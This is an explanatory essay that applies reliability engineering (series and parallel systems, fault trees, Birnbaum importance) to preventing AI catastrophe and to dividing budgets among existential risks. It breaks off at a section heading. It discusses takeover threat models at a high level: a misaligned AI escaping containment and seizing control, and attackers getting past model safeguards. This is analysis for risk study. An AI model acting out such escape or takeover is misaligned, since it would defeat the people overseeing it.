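# Series and parallel structure in preventing AI catastrophe

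## Series and parallel systems, and where each appears in AI risk

In reliability engineering, the study of how and how often machines fail, a series system works only if every component works, while a parallel system works if at least one component does. Engineers use these two ideas to calculate a machine's chance of failing from the chances that its parts fail. Large machines usually contain both arrangements.

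Preventing an AI catastrophe also involves both arrangements. AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways. For example, a system might escape human control, or someone might use AI to make a biological weapon. Prevention requires blocking every one of these ways, so they form a series system. Each can have several safeguards against it, and one working safeguard is enough, so the safeguards form a parallel system. The difference affects where effort should go because, by a standard measure of importance, an improvement is worth most on the weakest part of a series system and on the strongest part of a parallel one.

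### Components and reliability

A component is any part of a system that an analyst treats as a single unit that either works or fails. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the system. The textbook chapter *Reliability* (2021) splits a car into engine, transmission, exhaust, body, carburetor and brakes, but each of these has parts of its own.

The reliability of a component is the probability that it works throughout a stated period, so a reliability figure means little unless the period is stated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the government-backed International AI Safety Report, that skilled attackers got past the safeguards of AI models about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, such a safeguard would fail about 7 percent of the time against one attempt and almost always against a hundred.

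The engine and transmission of a car form a series system, because the car runs only if both work. With reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, the pair has a reliability of 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. For any number of independent components with reliabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the reliability R of a series system is the product:

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A series system is therefore never more reliable than its worst component, and a system with many components in series can be unreliable even when each component is good. For example, a series system of 100 components, each with a reliability of 0.99, works about 37 percent of the time.

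Brakes are the chapter's example of a parallel system. If the front brakes and the rear brakes each have a reliability of 0.99, and either set can stop the car, then the car fails to stop only when both sets fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Writing q for the failure probability of a component (q = 1 − p), the failure probability F of a parallel system is again a product:

F = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

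Losing one set of brakes does make a car harder to stop, as the chapter acknowledges in a footnote. If a driver needs full braking power, both sets must work, so the same brakes are in series. Whether a system is series or parallel therefore depends on what counts as success as well as on the hardware.

Both formulas assume independent failures, meaning that learning of one failure does not change the probability of another. The chapter's counterexample is a part whose heat changes its neighbor's chance of failing. The parallel formula depends heavily on this assumption. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) includes a calculation in which several safety techniques each fail one time in ten, but all fail together once in ten billion. Reaching that figure takes ten such techniques, and a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause defeats several components at once,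 would invalidate it.

Many systems are neither purely series nor purely parallel, such as a truck with eight tires that can drive on any four of them. *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, lecture notes by Huseby and Dahl at the University of Oslo, proves that for a given set of components, a series arrangement is the least reliable and a parallel arrangement the most reliable. The proof covers every system in which repairing a part never makes the system worse, except those that always work or always fail.

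### Routes and layers

Here, a route is one distinct way AI could lead to catastrophe, and a layer is one safeguard that blocks a given route if it works. Using several layers against the same route is called defense in depth, a term that AI developers now use in their own safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) compares it to measures against infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect, but together they substantially reduce the risk of infection.

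Some layers can be outside the AI model. The 2025 update sorts the layers into four groups: training methods that limit bad behavior, filters and other guardrails on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to resist or recover from harm. Controlling the sale of the reagents an attacker needs might be a further layer against a biological weapon.

Putting the two formulas together gives the survival probability, the probability that no route ends in catastrophe. For each route, multiply the failure probabilities of its layers. The result is the probability that the route gets through. Subtract it from one to get the probability that the layers hold, and then multiply these figures across all the routes:

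S = ∏ᵣ (1 − ∏ⱼ qᵣⱼ)

Here qᵣⱼ is the probability that layer j fails against route r, and the sign ∏ means "multiply over all of these."

Lohn (2025) applies the same formula to computer security in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. In the model, a network faces N independent attacks, each of which must beat n defenses that each fail with probability p. The probability that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. When the risk is small, this is close to N × pⁿ, so each extra defense lets the network withstand 1/p times as many attacks at the same risk. In Lohn's example, ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time hold the chance of a breach by five attackers to about one in a thousand. By the same formula, seventeen more defenses of that quality would hold the chance at about the same level against five million attackers.

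That result is encouraging for network security, but it only partly carries over to AI catastrophe. In Lohn's model, every attack meets the same defenses, so a new defense helps against all of them. Routes to catastrophe differ more than these attacks do. Controls on reagents may help a great deal against a biological weapon but do nothing about an AI that takes control by other means. Adding a layer of defense to every route could therefore require as many new safeguards as there are routes.

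Some layers guard several routes, as monitoring of how people use a model might. The combined formula is then no longer exact, because a failure of the shared layer weakens the defenses on several routes at once. But if the layers fail independently of one another, the true survival probability is at least as high as the formula gives. This follows from an inequality for independent components, which *Reliability* states and uses to put a lower bound on the reliability of a five-component example whose cut sets overlap.

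The structure of routes and layers is mathematically quite general. Huseby and Dahl show how to redraw any system covered by their proof as a series of parallel groups. Each group is a minimal cut set, meaning a set of components whose joint failure brings the system down and which contains no smaller such set. For AI, a minimal cut set would be a combination of safeguards whose joint failure lets a catastrophe through.

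A more serious doubt is that catastrophe may not require any component to fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) faults several standard methods of this family for tracing every accident to the failure of individual parts. These methods can miss dangers that arise from how parts interact, and they assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect defense in depth to help less with systemic risks, such as labor market disruption, than with accidents and misuse. The picture of routes and layers therefore fits a sudden takeover or an attack better than a gradual loss of control.

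### Describing catastrophe instead of safety

Risk analysts often start from the accident and work backward, so their terms describe how a system fails rather than how it works. They usually use a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below, joined by gates. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) defines an AND gate as one whose output occurs if all of its inputs occur, and an OR gate as one whose output occurs if any of its inputs occurs.

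In a fault tree for AI catastrophe, an OR gate joins the routes to catastrophe, since one open route is enough to cause it. An AND gate joins the layer failures within a route, since the route opens only if every layer fails. AND and OR swap places in a description of safety, because every route must be closed and one working layer is enough to close a route.

| | Safety requires | Catastrophe requires |
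|---|---|---|
| Across routes | all routes stay shut (AND, series) | at least one route opens (OR) |
| Across the layers of one route | at least one layer works (OR, parallel) | all layers fail (AND) |

Both columns describe the same situations. The opposite of "all of them work" is "at least one of them fails," and the opposite of "at least one works" is "all of them fail." Huseby and Dahl generalize this by giving every system a dual that works exactly when the original has failed. The dual of a series system is a parallel system, and vice versa.

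Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew a fault tree for a single route, in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then seizes control. Near the top of their tree are six conditions that must all hold:

- Superintelligence of this kind is possible.
- Someone builds the initial AI.
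- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

If any one of the six is missing, this catastrophe does not happen. In terms of safety, the six are therefore a parallel system, though only some of them are safeguards that anyone could strengthen. Whether such a superintelligence is possible, for example, is a fact about the world that no one can change.

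An argument about AI risk can sound reassuring if it lists six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, or alarming if it lists the routes to catastrophe that must all stay blocked. Both lists can be correct, because the first describes the steps within a single route and the second describes the whole set of routes.

### A worked example

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on their tree because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. Ten years later, methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophe scenarios were still limited, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject. The numbers below are therefore not estimates and only illustrate how the arithmetic works.

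The example has three routes with two layers each. In route A, a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, takes control. In route B, someone misuses AI to make a biological weapon. In route C, a small group uses AI to help it seize power. These routes roughly match dangers that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named in an essay. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes them as "autonomy risks," "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power."

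| Route | Failure probabilities of its layers | Probability that the route gets through | Probability that the layers hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a misaligned AI takes control | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B: misuse for a biological weapon | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C: a small group seizes power | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The survival probability is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.470, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.530. Adding the three route probabilities would give 0.62, which is too high because the sum counts a case once for each route that opens, even when two or three open together.

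The table shows both structures. Route A's two layers work with probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.5, but together they hold with probability 0.6, higher than either alone. Across the routes, however, the overall probability of survival is 0.470, lower than for any single route. Closing route C completely would raise survival only from 0.470 to 0.480, whereas doing the same for route A would raise it to 0.784.

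### Birnbaum importance

A standard measure for such comparisons is Birnbaum importance, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. A component's Birnbaum importance is the amount by which the system's reliability R rises per unit rise in the component's reliability pᵢ, with the reliabilities of all other components held fixed. This is the partial derivative ∂R/∂pᵢ. Rausand derives its main properties in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

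It also equals the probability that the component is critical, meaning that, given the states of the other components, the system works if and only if this one does. This second interpretation is easier to reason with.

When two independent components are in series, the system's reliability is R = p₁p₂, so the importance of component 1 is p₂ and the importance of component 2 is p₁. The less reliable component is therefore more important. If we ignore route C, routes A and B form a series system with reliabilities 0.6 and 0.8, which gives a system reliability of 0.48. Raising A's reliability by 0.1 increases this to 0.56, while raising B's by 0.1 increases it only to 0.54. In longer chains, too, the least reliable component is the most important. In an example from ReliaWiki's *Reliability Importance*, with reliabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the weakest component has an importance of 0.8 ×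 0.9 = 0.72, and the same calculation gives 0.63 and 0.56 for the other two.

For two components in parallel, the reliability is R = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The importance of component 1 is now 1 − p₂, the failure probability of component 2, and the importance of component 2 is 1 − p₁. The more reliable component therefore matters more. For example, the layers of route A have reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Raising the weaker layer's reliability by 0.1 cuts the probability that the route gets past both layers from 0.4 to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, while raising the stronger layer's by 0.1 cuts it to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

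The idea of a critical component helps explain the parallel result, which surprises many people. A layer in a parallel system makes a difference only when every other layer has failed. In route A, the weaker layer fails 80 percent of the time, so the outcome often depends on the stronger layer. The outcome depends on the weaker layer less often, because the stronger layer fails less often. In a series system, a component makes a difference only when every other component works, and this happens most often for the weakest component because the others are all more reliable.

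Birnbaum importance ranks components by the effect of equal absolute improvements, so it treats a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 as the same size of step as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. One could measure steps differently. If a typical improvement halves a component's failure probability, then improving either component in route A has the same effect, because halving either the 0.8 or the 0.5 cuts the product from 0.4 to 0.2. Rausand reaches a matching result with improvement potential, the gain from making a component perfect, which ranks all parallel components equally. In series, both alternatives still put the weakest component first. The advice to fix the weakest route therefore depends less on how one measures a step than the advice to reinforce the strongest layer does.

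The measure also ignores cost, as Huseby and Dahl remark of all the importance measures they present. Hwang (2005), in *A Hierarchy of Importance Indices*, recommends giving the more important components first attention under a fixed budget only "if everything else is equal," which it seldom is. In route A the stronger layer has an importance of 0.8 and the weaker one 0.5, so the weaker layer becomes the better investment once improving the stronger one costs more than 1.6 times as much as the same improvement to the weaker one. Dividing a budget therefore also requires knowing how much each extra dollar would improve each component.

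## Dividing a budget among several existential risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. Several existential risks form a series system, because humanity has to survive every one of them. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget among such risks and tested whether people divide it that way. Their model includes how much improvement each dollar buys, which Birnbaum importance leaves out.

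### The problem

Two numbers describe each risk. Baseline survival, sᵢ, is the probability of surviving risk i if nobody spends anything more on it. Addressability, aᵢ, is how much that probability rises per unit of money. If risk i receives an amount vᵢ, the probability of surviving it becomes sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ, and the overall survival probability is

S = ∏ᵢ (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ)

The decision-maker divides the budget T into nonnegative amounts vᵢ to make S as large as possible. The model assumes that the risks are independent, that each dollar spent on a risk reduces it as much as the one before, and that spending the whole budget on one risk would not eliminate it.

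Because the probabilities multiply, the benefit of raising one depends on the proportion by which it grows. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes with survival probabilities of 4 and 40 percent. Raising the first from 4 to 9 percent makes the chance of surviving both 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6 percent. Raising the second from 40 to 80 percent makes it only 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2 percent. The 5-point improvement helps more because it more than doubles the first probability, while the 40-point improvement only doubles the second.

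If each of those improvements used up the whole budget and the money could be divided, spending 60 percent on the first catastrophe and 40 percent on the second would do better than either improvement alone. The survival probabilities would be 7 percent for the first and 56 percent for the second, or 3.9 percent overall.

### Deriving the best split

The solution depends on the ratio cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call the complacency of a risk. We can think of it as the amount of money that would raise survival from zero to its baseline at the risk's present rate of return. A risk has low complacency if it is likely to kill us, cheap to reduce, or both.

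Since sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ equals aᵢ(cᵢ + vᵢ), the survival probability becomes

S = (∏ᵢ aᵢ) × ∏ᵢ (cᵢ + vᵢ)

Spending does not change the first product, so only the second matters. Its factors always add up to the same total, the sum of all the complacencies plus the budget. When several positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal (5 × 5 is more than 4 × 6). The best split therefore makes the factors cᵢ + vᵢ as equal as possible.

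They cannot always be made fully equal, because money can raise them but not lower them. So the first dollars go to the risk with the lowest complacency until it draws level with the next lowest. Those two then share the money until they reach the third, and so on until the budget runs out. If k risks end up with money, and c̄ is their average complacency, each of them receives

vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

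Each funded risk gets an equal share of the budget plus a correction, which is positive if its complacency is below average and negative if it is above. Every other risk gets nothing. The same rule follows from the effect of a marginal dollar, since a dollar spent on risk i raises S by S/(cᵢ + vᵢ), which is the risk's Birnbaum importance times its addressability.

Suppose two risks have baseline survival of 0.5 and 0.6 and addressability of 0.4 and 0.35, and the budget is 1. Their complacencies are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and 0.6/0.35 = 1.71. The first 0.46 of the budget goes to risk 1, which brings the two level. The remaining 0.54 is split equally between them, so risk 1 receives about 0.73 in all and risk 2 about 0.27.

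| Spending on risks 1 and 2 | Survive risk 1 | Survive risk 2 | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.475 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.540 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.5425 |
| 0.73 and 0.27 (best) | 0.793 | 0.694 | 0.550 |

Risk 1 starts out more dangerous than the other risk but ends up less dangerous. The best split continues to favor risk 1 after the two survival probabilities cross, rather than equalizing them, because money is still more effective against it.

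Equal spending across risks is best only when their complacencies are equal. Humanity must survive every risk, so neglecting one can be fatal, but it doesn't follow that a dollar does as much good on one risk as on another. In the example, risk 1 should get the whole budget if that budget is below 0.46. If the whole budget could raise the chance of surviving a third risk only from a baseline of 0.9 to 0.98, that risk would have a complacency of 11.25 and should get nothing.

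The even split in the table loses less than one percentage point of survival probability because the two risks are so alike. The loss can be much larger. With baselines of 0.1 and 0.8 and addressabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, spending everything on the first risk gives a survival probability of 0.48, while an even split gives only 0.30.

### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues ran their first experiment in November 2023. They recruited 1,199 Americans online and analyzed the answers of the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Each participant played the executive director of an organization that works to reduce existential risk, with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three independent disasters. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it. Their goal was to minimize the probability that any of the three happened.

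Each participant did six of 120 different tasks. To create the tasks, the researchers first chose 120 ways of dividing the money. For each one, they then searched through random combinations of baseline survival and addressability for a task whose best answer matched it. This ensured that neither spreading the money nor concentrating it would be right by default.

Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. Mean entropy was 0.83 for the best answers and 1.03 for the participants' answers. Elga and colleagues describe this as a bias in the mean allocations, but an average can be more even than the individual choices behind it. If half of the participants spent everything on one risk and half spent everything on another, the average would be an even split between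 the two. Disagreement among participants could therefore explain some of the gap.

This weakness has less effect on the other finding, that participants gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple rule in which a risk's share falls with its baseline survival and rises with its addressability, with a separate weight on each. The weights that matched the best answers were 3.63 on baseline survival and 2.98 on addressability, while those that matched the participants' answers were 0.97 and 2.39. So participants responded to addressability about 80 percent as strongly as they should have, but to baseline survival only about 27 percent as strongly.

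Their answers also don't suggest that they misread the task by maximizing the sum of the survival probabilities instead of the product. In that case they should have put the whole budget on the most addressable risk, and they did not.

A second experiment, in January 2024, tested whether the wording of the first had caused its results. It gave new participants the same 120 tasks but described spending as raising the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of lowering the chance of the disaster. One group of 797 saw only this change. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each survival probability. In the two-risk example above, the factors would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.95/0.6 = 1.58. Ranking risks by this factor is the same as ranking them by complacency, so this group could read the correct order of priority from the factors.

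The new wording did not help. Average answers were similar across the three framings, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 and 2,072 participants in total. Elga and colleagues also report paired t-tests that found no difference at all between framings, but those tests could not have found one, because three shares that add up to 1 average one third under any framing. The correlations are better evidence, as is a regression designed for shares, which found no significant effect. If anything, the new wording made matters worse. The fitted weight on baseline survival fell to 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second. The multiplying factor also confused people: 59 percent of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third under the other framings.

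### The worst-first heuristic

An earlier set of experiments seems to show the opposite mistake. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) studied what it calls conjunctive risk, where success requires several uncertain things to go right. In nine experiments with 3,653 participants, people put too much effort into the requirement least likely to be met.

In one of the researchers' examples, success needs two independent events with probabilities of 20 and 40 percent. Someone can raise the first by 15 percentage points or the second by 30. Both options make the overall chance 14 percent, so neither is better. The researchers expected people to choose the 30 points because 30 is the bigger number, but most of their evidence contradicted this prediction.

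Participants in the first study could improve their odds of winning a small bonus by typing "ab" repeatedly. They accepted 59 percent of offers to improve the weaker link and 49 percent of offers to improve the stronger link, although both required the same typing and gave the same overall chance of winning. In the second study, improving the stronger link was the better deal because its improvement was one to four points larger. People still accepted those offers 5 to 9 percentage points less often.

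In *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, Feiler says participants are right that a one-point gain is worth more on the weaker link, but that they use this logic "like a sledgehammer."

The two sets of results are partly compatible. Lewis and colleagues mostly asked people to accept or refuse one improvement, or to pick one of two, while Elga and colleagues asked people to divide a sum. A person can favor the weaker link and still give it too little. In the two-risk example, somebody who spends 60 percent on risk 1 favors the worse risk but gives it less than the 73 percent it should get.

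That doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Elga's participants gave addressability too much weight relative to baseline survival, which should lead them to choose the 30-point improvement over the 15-point one. Lewis's participants tended to do the opposite. Attention might explain some of the difference, since Lewis and colleagues found signs that less attentive participants favored the stronger link. But when the multiplying factor screened out 59 percent of Elga's participants, those who remained still gave baseline survival little weight. The direction of the error probably depends on how the choice is set up, so neither paper is a safe basis for predicting which way a real funder will err.

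A third experiment falls on Elga's side. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent chance of losing all their earnings and being unable to earn more. Each £0.02 they spent halved the risk in that round. The rounds form a series system in time, and a player who faced a 5 percent risk every round and never paid to reduce it would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting to the end. Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

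To improve decisions, Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers choose among complete budgets, each labeled with its effect on overall risk, instead of comparing projects one at a time. The worst-first experiments give this suggestion some support. The bias persisted when people saw the overall chance of success beside a single improvement, but it did not appear when Lewis and colleagues presented the same options as a choice between two whole lotteries.

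### Large risks and overdetermined catastrophes

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses how risks combine, mainly in Appendix D. He concludes that larger risks matter disproportionately.

Two independent risks of 10 and 20 percent give a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 percent. Eliminating the larger risk leaves 10 percent, a reduction of 18 percentage points. Eliminating the smaller one leaves 20 percent, a reduction of 8 points. The larger risk is twice as probable but 2.25 times as important to eliminate. For any two independent risks, the ratio of importance equals the ratio of their odds, r/(1 − r), where r is the probability of the catastrophe. For risks of 90 and 10 percent, that ratio is 81 to 1.

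Ord adds that the imbalance grows when risks are correlated. In the extreme case, the 10 percent catastrophe happens only in futures where the 20 percent one happens too, so eliminating the smaller risk achieves nothing.

Ord also proposes dividing resources among risks in proportion to each one's contribution to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. He gives no proof. In the two-risk example, eliminating risk 1 would raise the survival probability by 30 percentage points and eliminating risk 2 would raise it by 20, so the rule gives a 60 to 40 split. The survival probability under that split is 0.548, which is better than under the even split and slightly worse than under the best one.

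The same arithmetic explains overdetermined catastrophes, which are so likely by several routes that blocking one of them barely changes the outcome. In the running example, removing route A, takeover by a misaligned AI, raises the probability of survival by 31 percentage points. Suppose instead that route B, a biological weapon, gets through with probability 0.95 rather than 0.2. The probability of survival is then 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.029, and removing route A raises it only to 0.049, a gain of 2 percentage points.

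In both cases, removing route A multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor, 1/0.6 or about 1.67. A high risk from route B therefore doesn't change how work on route A compares with work on route C. It makes both less valuable relative to working on B or spending the money on something unrelated to survival.

Overdetermination also makes projects look less valuable separately than they are together. With route B at 0.95, closing A alone gains 2 points and closing B alone gains 56, but closing both gains 95. If A and B both got through with probability 0.95, closing either one would gain about 5 points and closing both would gain nearly 98. A funder who judged the two projects separately might reject both. When a pair of routes looks hopeless, that is therefore as much a reason to plan to close both together as it is to give up.

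Later risks have a similar effect. If humanity is likely to go extinct soon anyway, averting one danger now gains less. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, builds on a model in which humanity faces a risk of extinction every century. Suppose that each century survived has the same value and the risk per century never changes. Surviving this century is then worth 10 centuries of value, counting this one, if the risk is 10 percent, but only 2 if the risk is 50 percent. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a fifth as much in the second case. Pessimism about the future can thus weaken the case for reducing a particular risk.

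### Small risks

All of these effects shrink when the risks are small. When Elga posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Vasco pointed out that its example task had disaster probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which together leave less than a 0.1 percent chance of survival. He thought the real near-term risks of extinction were far lower, and that the problem is nearly additive for such risks.

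His argument runs as follows. Let two risks have probabilities r₁ and r₂, and let spending reduce them by d₁ and d₂. The gain in survival is

(1 − r₂)d₁ + (1 − r₁)d₂ + d₁d₂

If neither risk exceeds about 10 percent, the two brackets are close to 1. If the reductions are also small, the last term is negligible. The gain is then roughly d₁ + d₂, so one can compare projects by the risk each removes per dollar, without considering how large each risk was initially.

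Elga largely agreed, noting that Ord makes the point about very small risks in Appendix D, and replied with a way to measure the error. If two risks have survival probabilities s₁ and s₂, a small improvement to the first is worth s₂/s₁ times as much as an equal improvement to the second. Working on the more dangerous risk therefore gains 10 percent more when the survival probabilities are 90 and 99 percent, and about 24 percent more when they are 80 and 99 percent. In the running example, the formula gives 33 percent for routes A and B and 63 percent for A and C.

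A difference of 10 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about what any project achieves, so the objection is right about baseline survival for risks of that size. But it does not justify equal spending. In the additive problem with constant returns, the best plan is to spend the entire budget on whichever risk falls most per dollar, so an even split would, if anything, be further from the best plan.

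The additive shortcut also becomes less accurate as the number of risks grows. Twenty independent risks of 5 percent each leave a 36 percent chance of survival. Cutting one of them by a percentage point raises overall survival by about 0.38 points, whereas simple addition would give a full point. The shortcut still ranks the twenty risks correctly, but it fails as a way to decide how much to spend on them in total.

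### Diminishing returns and missing information

Elga and colleagues acknowledge that constant returns are unrealistic in most situations. The first million dollars spent on a neglected risk usually achieves more than the hundredth million, which favors spreading the money across risks.

Suppose again that, in the two-risk example, the whole budget would cut risk 1 from 0.5 to 0.1, or risk 2 from 0.4 to 0.05, but that each successive dollar removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk. The best split moves from 73 and 27 percent to about 57 and 43 percent, which gives a survival probability of 0.669, compared with 0.667 for an even split. Elga's participants were told that returns were constant, so their answers were still wrong for the task. But their habit of spreading money may work well enough when returns diminish.

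*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in missile defense. A commander has a fixed number of interceptors to fire each round and learns only at the end of the round which threats remain. Each extra shot at the same threat adds less than the one before, because an earlier shot may already have destroyed it. One possible goal is to destroy every threat before a deadline, which is a series problem. If the threats are equally hard to hit, dividing the shots evenly is optimal. If there are two threats and one is harder to hit, the best first round puts a larger share of the shots on the harder one when the deadline is further away.

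The other large assumption is that the risks are independent. The formula for the best split multiplies their separate survival probabilities and treats each dollar as reducing only one risk. It leaves out projects that reduce several risks at once, as better international coordination might, and it would be inaccurate for risks that share a cause.

Unlike real funders, Elga's participants could also see the exact baseline survival and addressability of every risk. Chen and colleagues found that an even division remains sensible when the commander does not know how difficult each threat is. Similarly, the case for concentrating money on one existential risk is only as good as the estimates of that risk's probability and of what the money would achieve.

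## Soares's argument that many things must all go right

The calculation of the best way to split a budget among existential risks assumes that the risks are independent. Nate Soares's argument about AI also has a series structure, but he thinks its components are strongly correlated. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.

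Soares argued that ruin is the default and that survival requires an improbable chain of events. He was replying to people who thought he was predicting an improbable chain of disasters.

### The conditions for survival

Soares lists about fifteen conditions under three headings and says the list is incomplete.

Soares's first conditions concern the state of the world. There must be some way to use an early AGI to stop anyone from destroying the world, and a leading developer must know of it and accept it. That developer also needs enough time to build the system, align it and put it to use. Soares thinks this probably requires either one organization with a lead of several years, or great caution from every organization that could build AGI. Governments must also not disrupt the effort.

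In technical alignment, researchers must work closely with the people building AGI, notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and make real progress. Researchers will need a lot of time unless many people can share the work efficiently. They must also do much of the work before they have an AGI to study, or the world must hold off deploying a misaligned AGI until they finish.

The last heading covers how the organization developing AGI behaves. The team that first gets AGI must care about alignment in the right way. Its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, even when experts disagree and time is short. Staff must notice signs of danger and have enough standing to be heard. The team must not break up or leak its technology, since a leak might cut its lead from three years to six months.

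Soares leaves out misuse. If humanity met all of these conditions, he would be fairly optimistic that the people involved would behave reasonably, and he would consider the remaining risks moderate. His 90 percent therefore covers only misaligned AI, route A in the running example.

### A series system inside one route

Soares's components are conditions for success rather than routes to catastrophe. They still form a series system, because survival in his model requires all of them to hold. His title describes ruin as "disjunctive" because one failed condition is enough to cause it.

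Soares's argument seems to conflict with the rule that one working layer is enough to block a route. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, which covers a similar route, six things must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. The two accounts are consistent if we read Soares as describing a single layer, a safe AGI that somebody deploys in time to protect the world. That layer has many parts, and all of them must work for it to protect the world.

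If the route has no other layer of defense, humanity's survival depends entirely on whether all the conditions hold. Another layer raises the chance of survival. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all the conditions hold, but humanity also has an independent 30 percent chance of defeating a misaligned AI once it acts. The probability of survival is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.

A commenter called titotal raised this problem under Soares's post, objecting that Soares treats an AI victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution and that machines could far exceed it. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human learning about Go after about three days of playing against itself. Bensinger called this a strong hint rather than a proof.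 The example only partly answers titotal's objection, because Go has fixed and fully known rules, while an AI trying to take over would have to act in a world it knows only partly.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

Any outcome can look unlikely if someone lists enough things that must happen first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named this mistake the *multiple stage fallacy*. His example came from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method put his chance of passing the last two at 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

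Yudkowsky describes three errors behind the fallacy:

- The forecaster fails to assume, when judging a later stage, that all the earlier ones have already gone through.
- The list includes stages that events could bypass.
- People avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list produces a smaller product whatever the truth is.

Multiplication itself is not the mistake. For any three events, the probability that all of them happen is exactly

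P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The last two factors are hard to estimate because a world in which A has already happened may be quite different from today's.

Soares had discussed the fallacy about eight months before his post, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. Soares pointed out that anyone who gives each of n steps a probability near one half will get a result near 1/2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. He also made quick estimates of his own, and got 77 percent using a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and 69 percent using a six-premise version, although his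 opinion had not changed in between.

The reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy makes an outcome look too likely. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, TFD describes how slightly overestimating each of many ways for something to happen can make it seem almost certain. Listing many conditions for survival can make failure seem too likely in the same way, since each condition adds another way to fail.

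Soares gave an example of such a list in 2021. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. Soares said the numbers were not his own, and that he wanted forecasters to compare such a list with the usual list of steps toward catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, because a mediocre research field could still solve an easy problem. He added that if some underlying factor connects the premises, that factor should itself be a premise.

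### General competence as the shared factor

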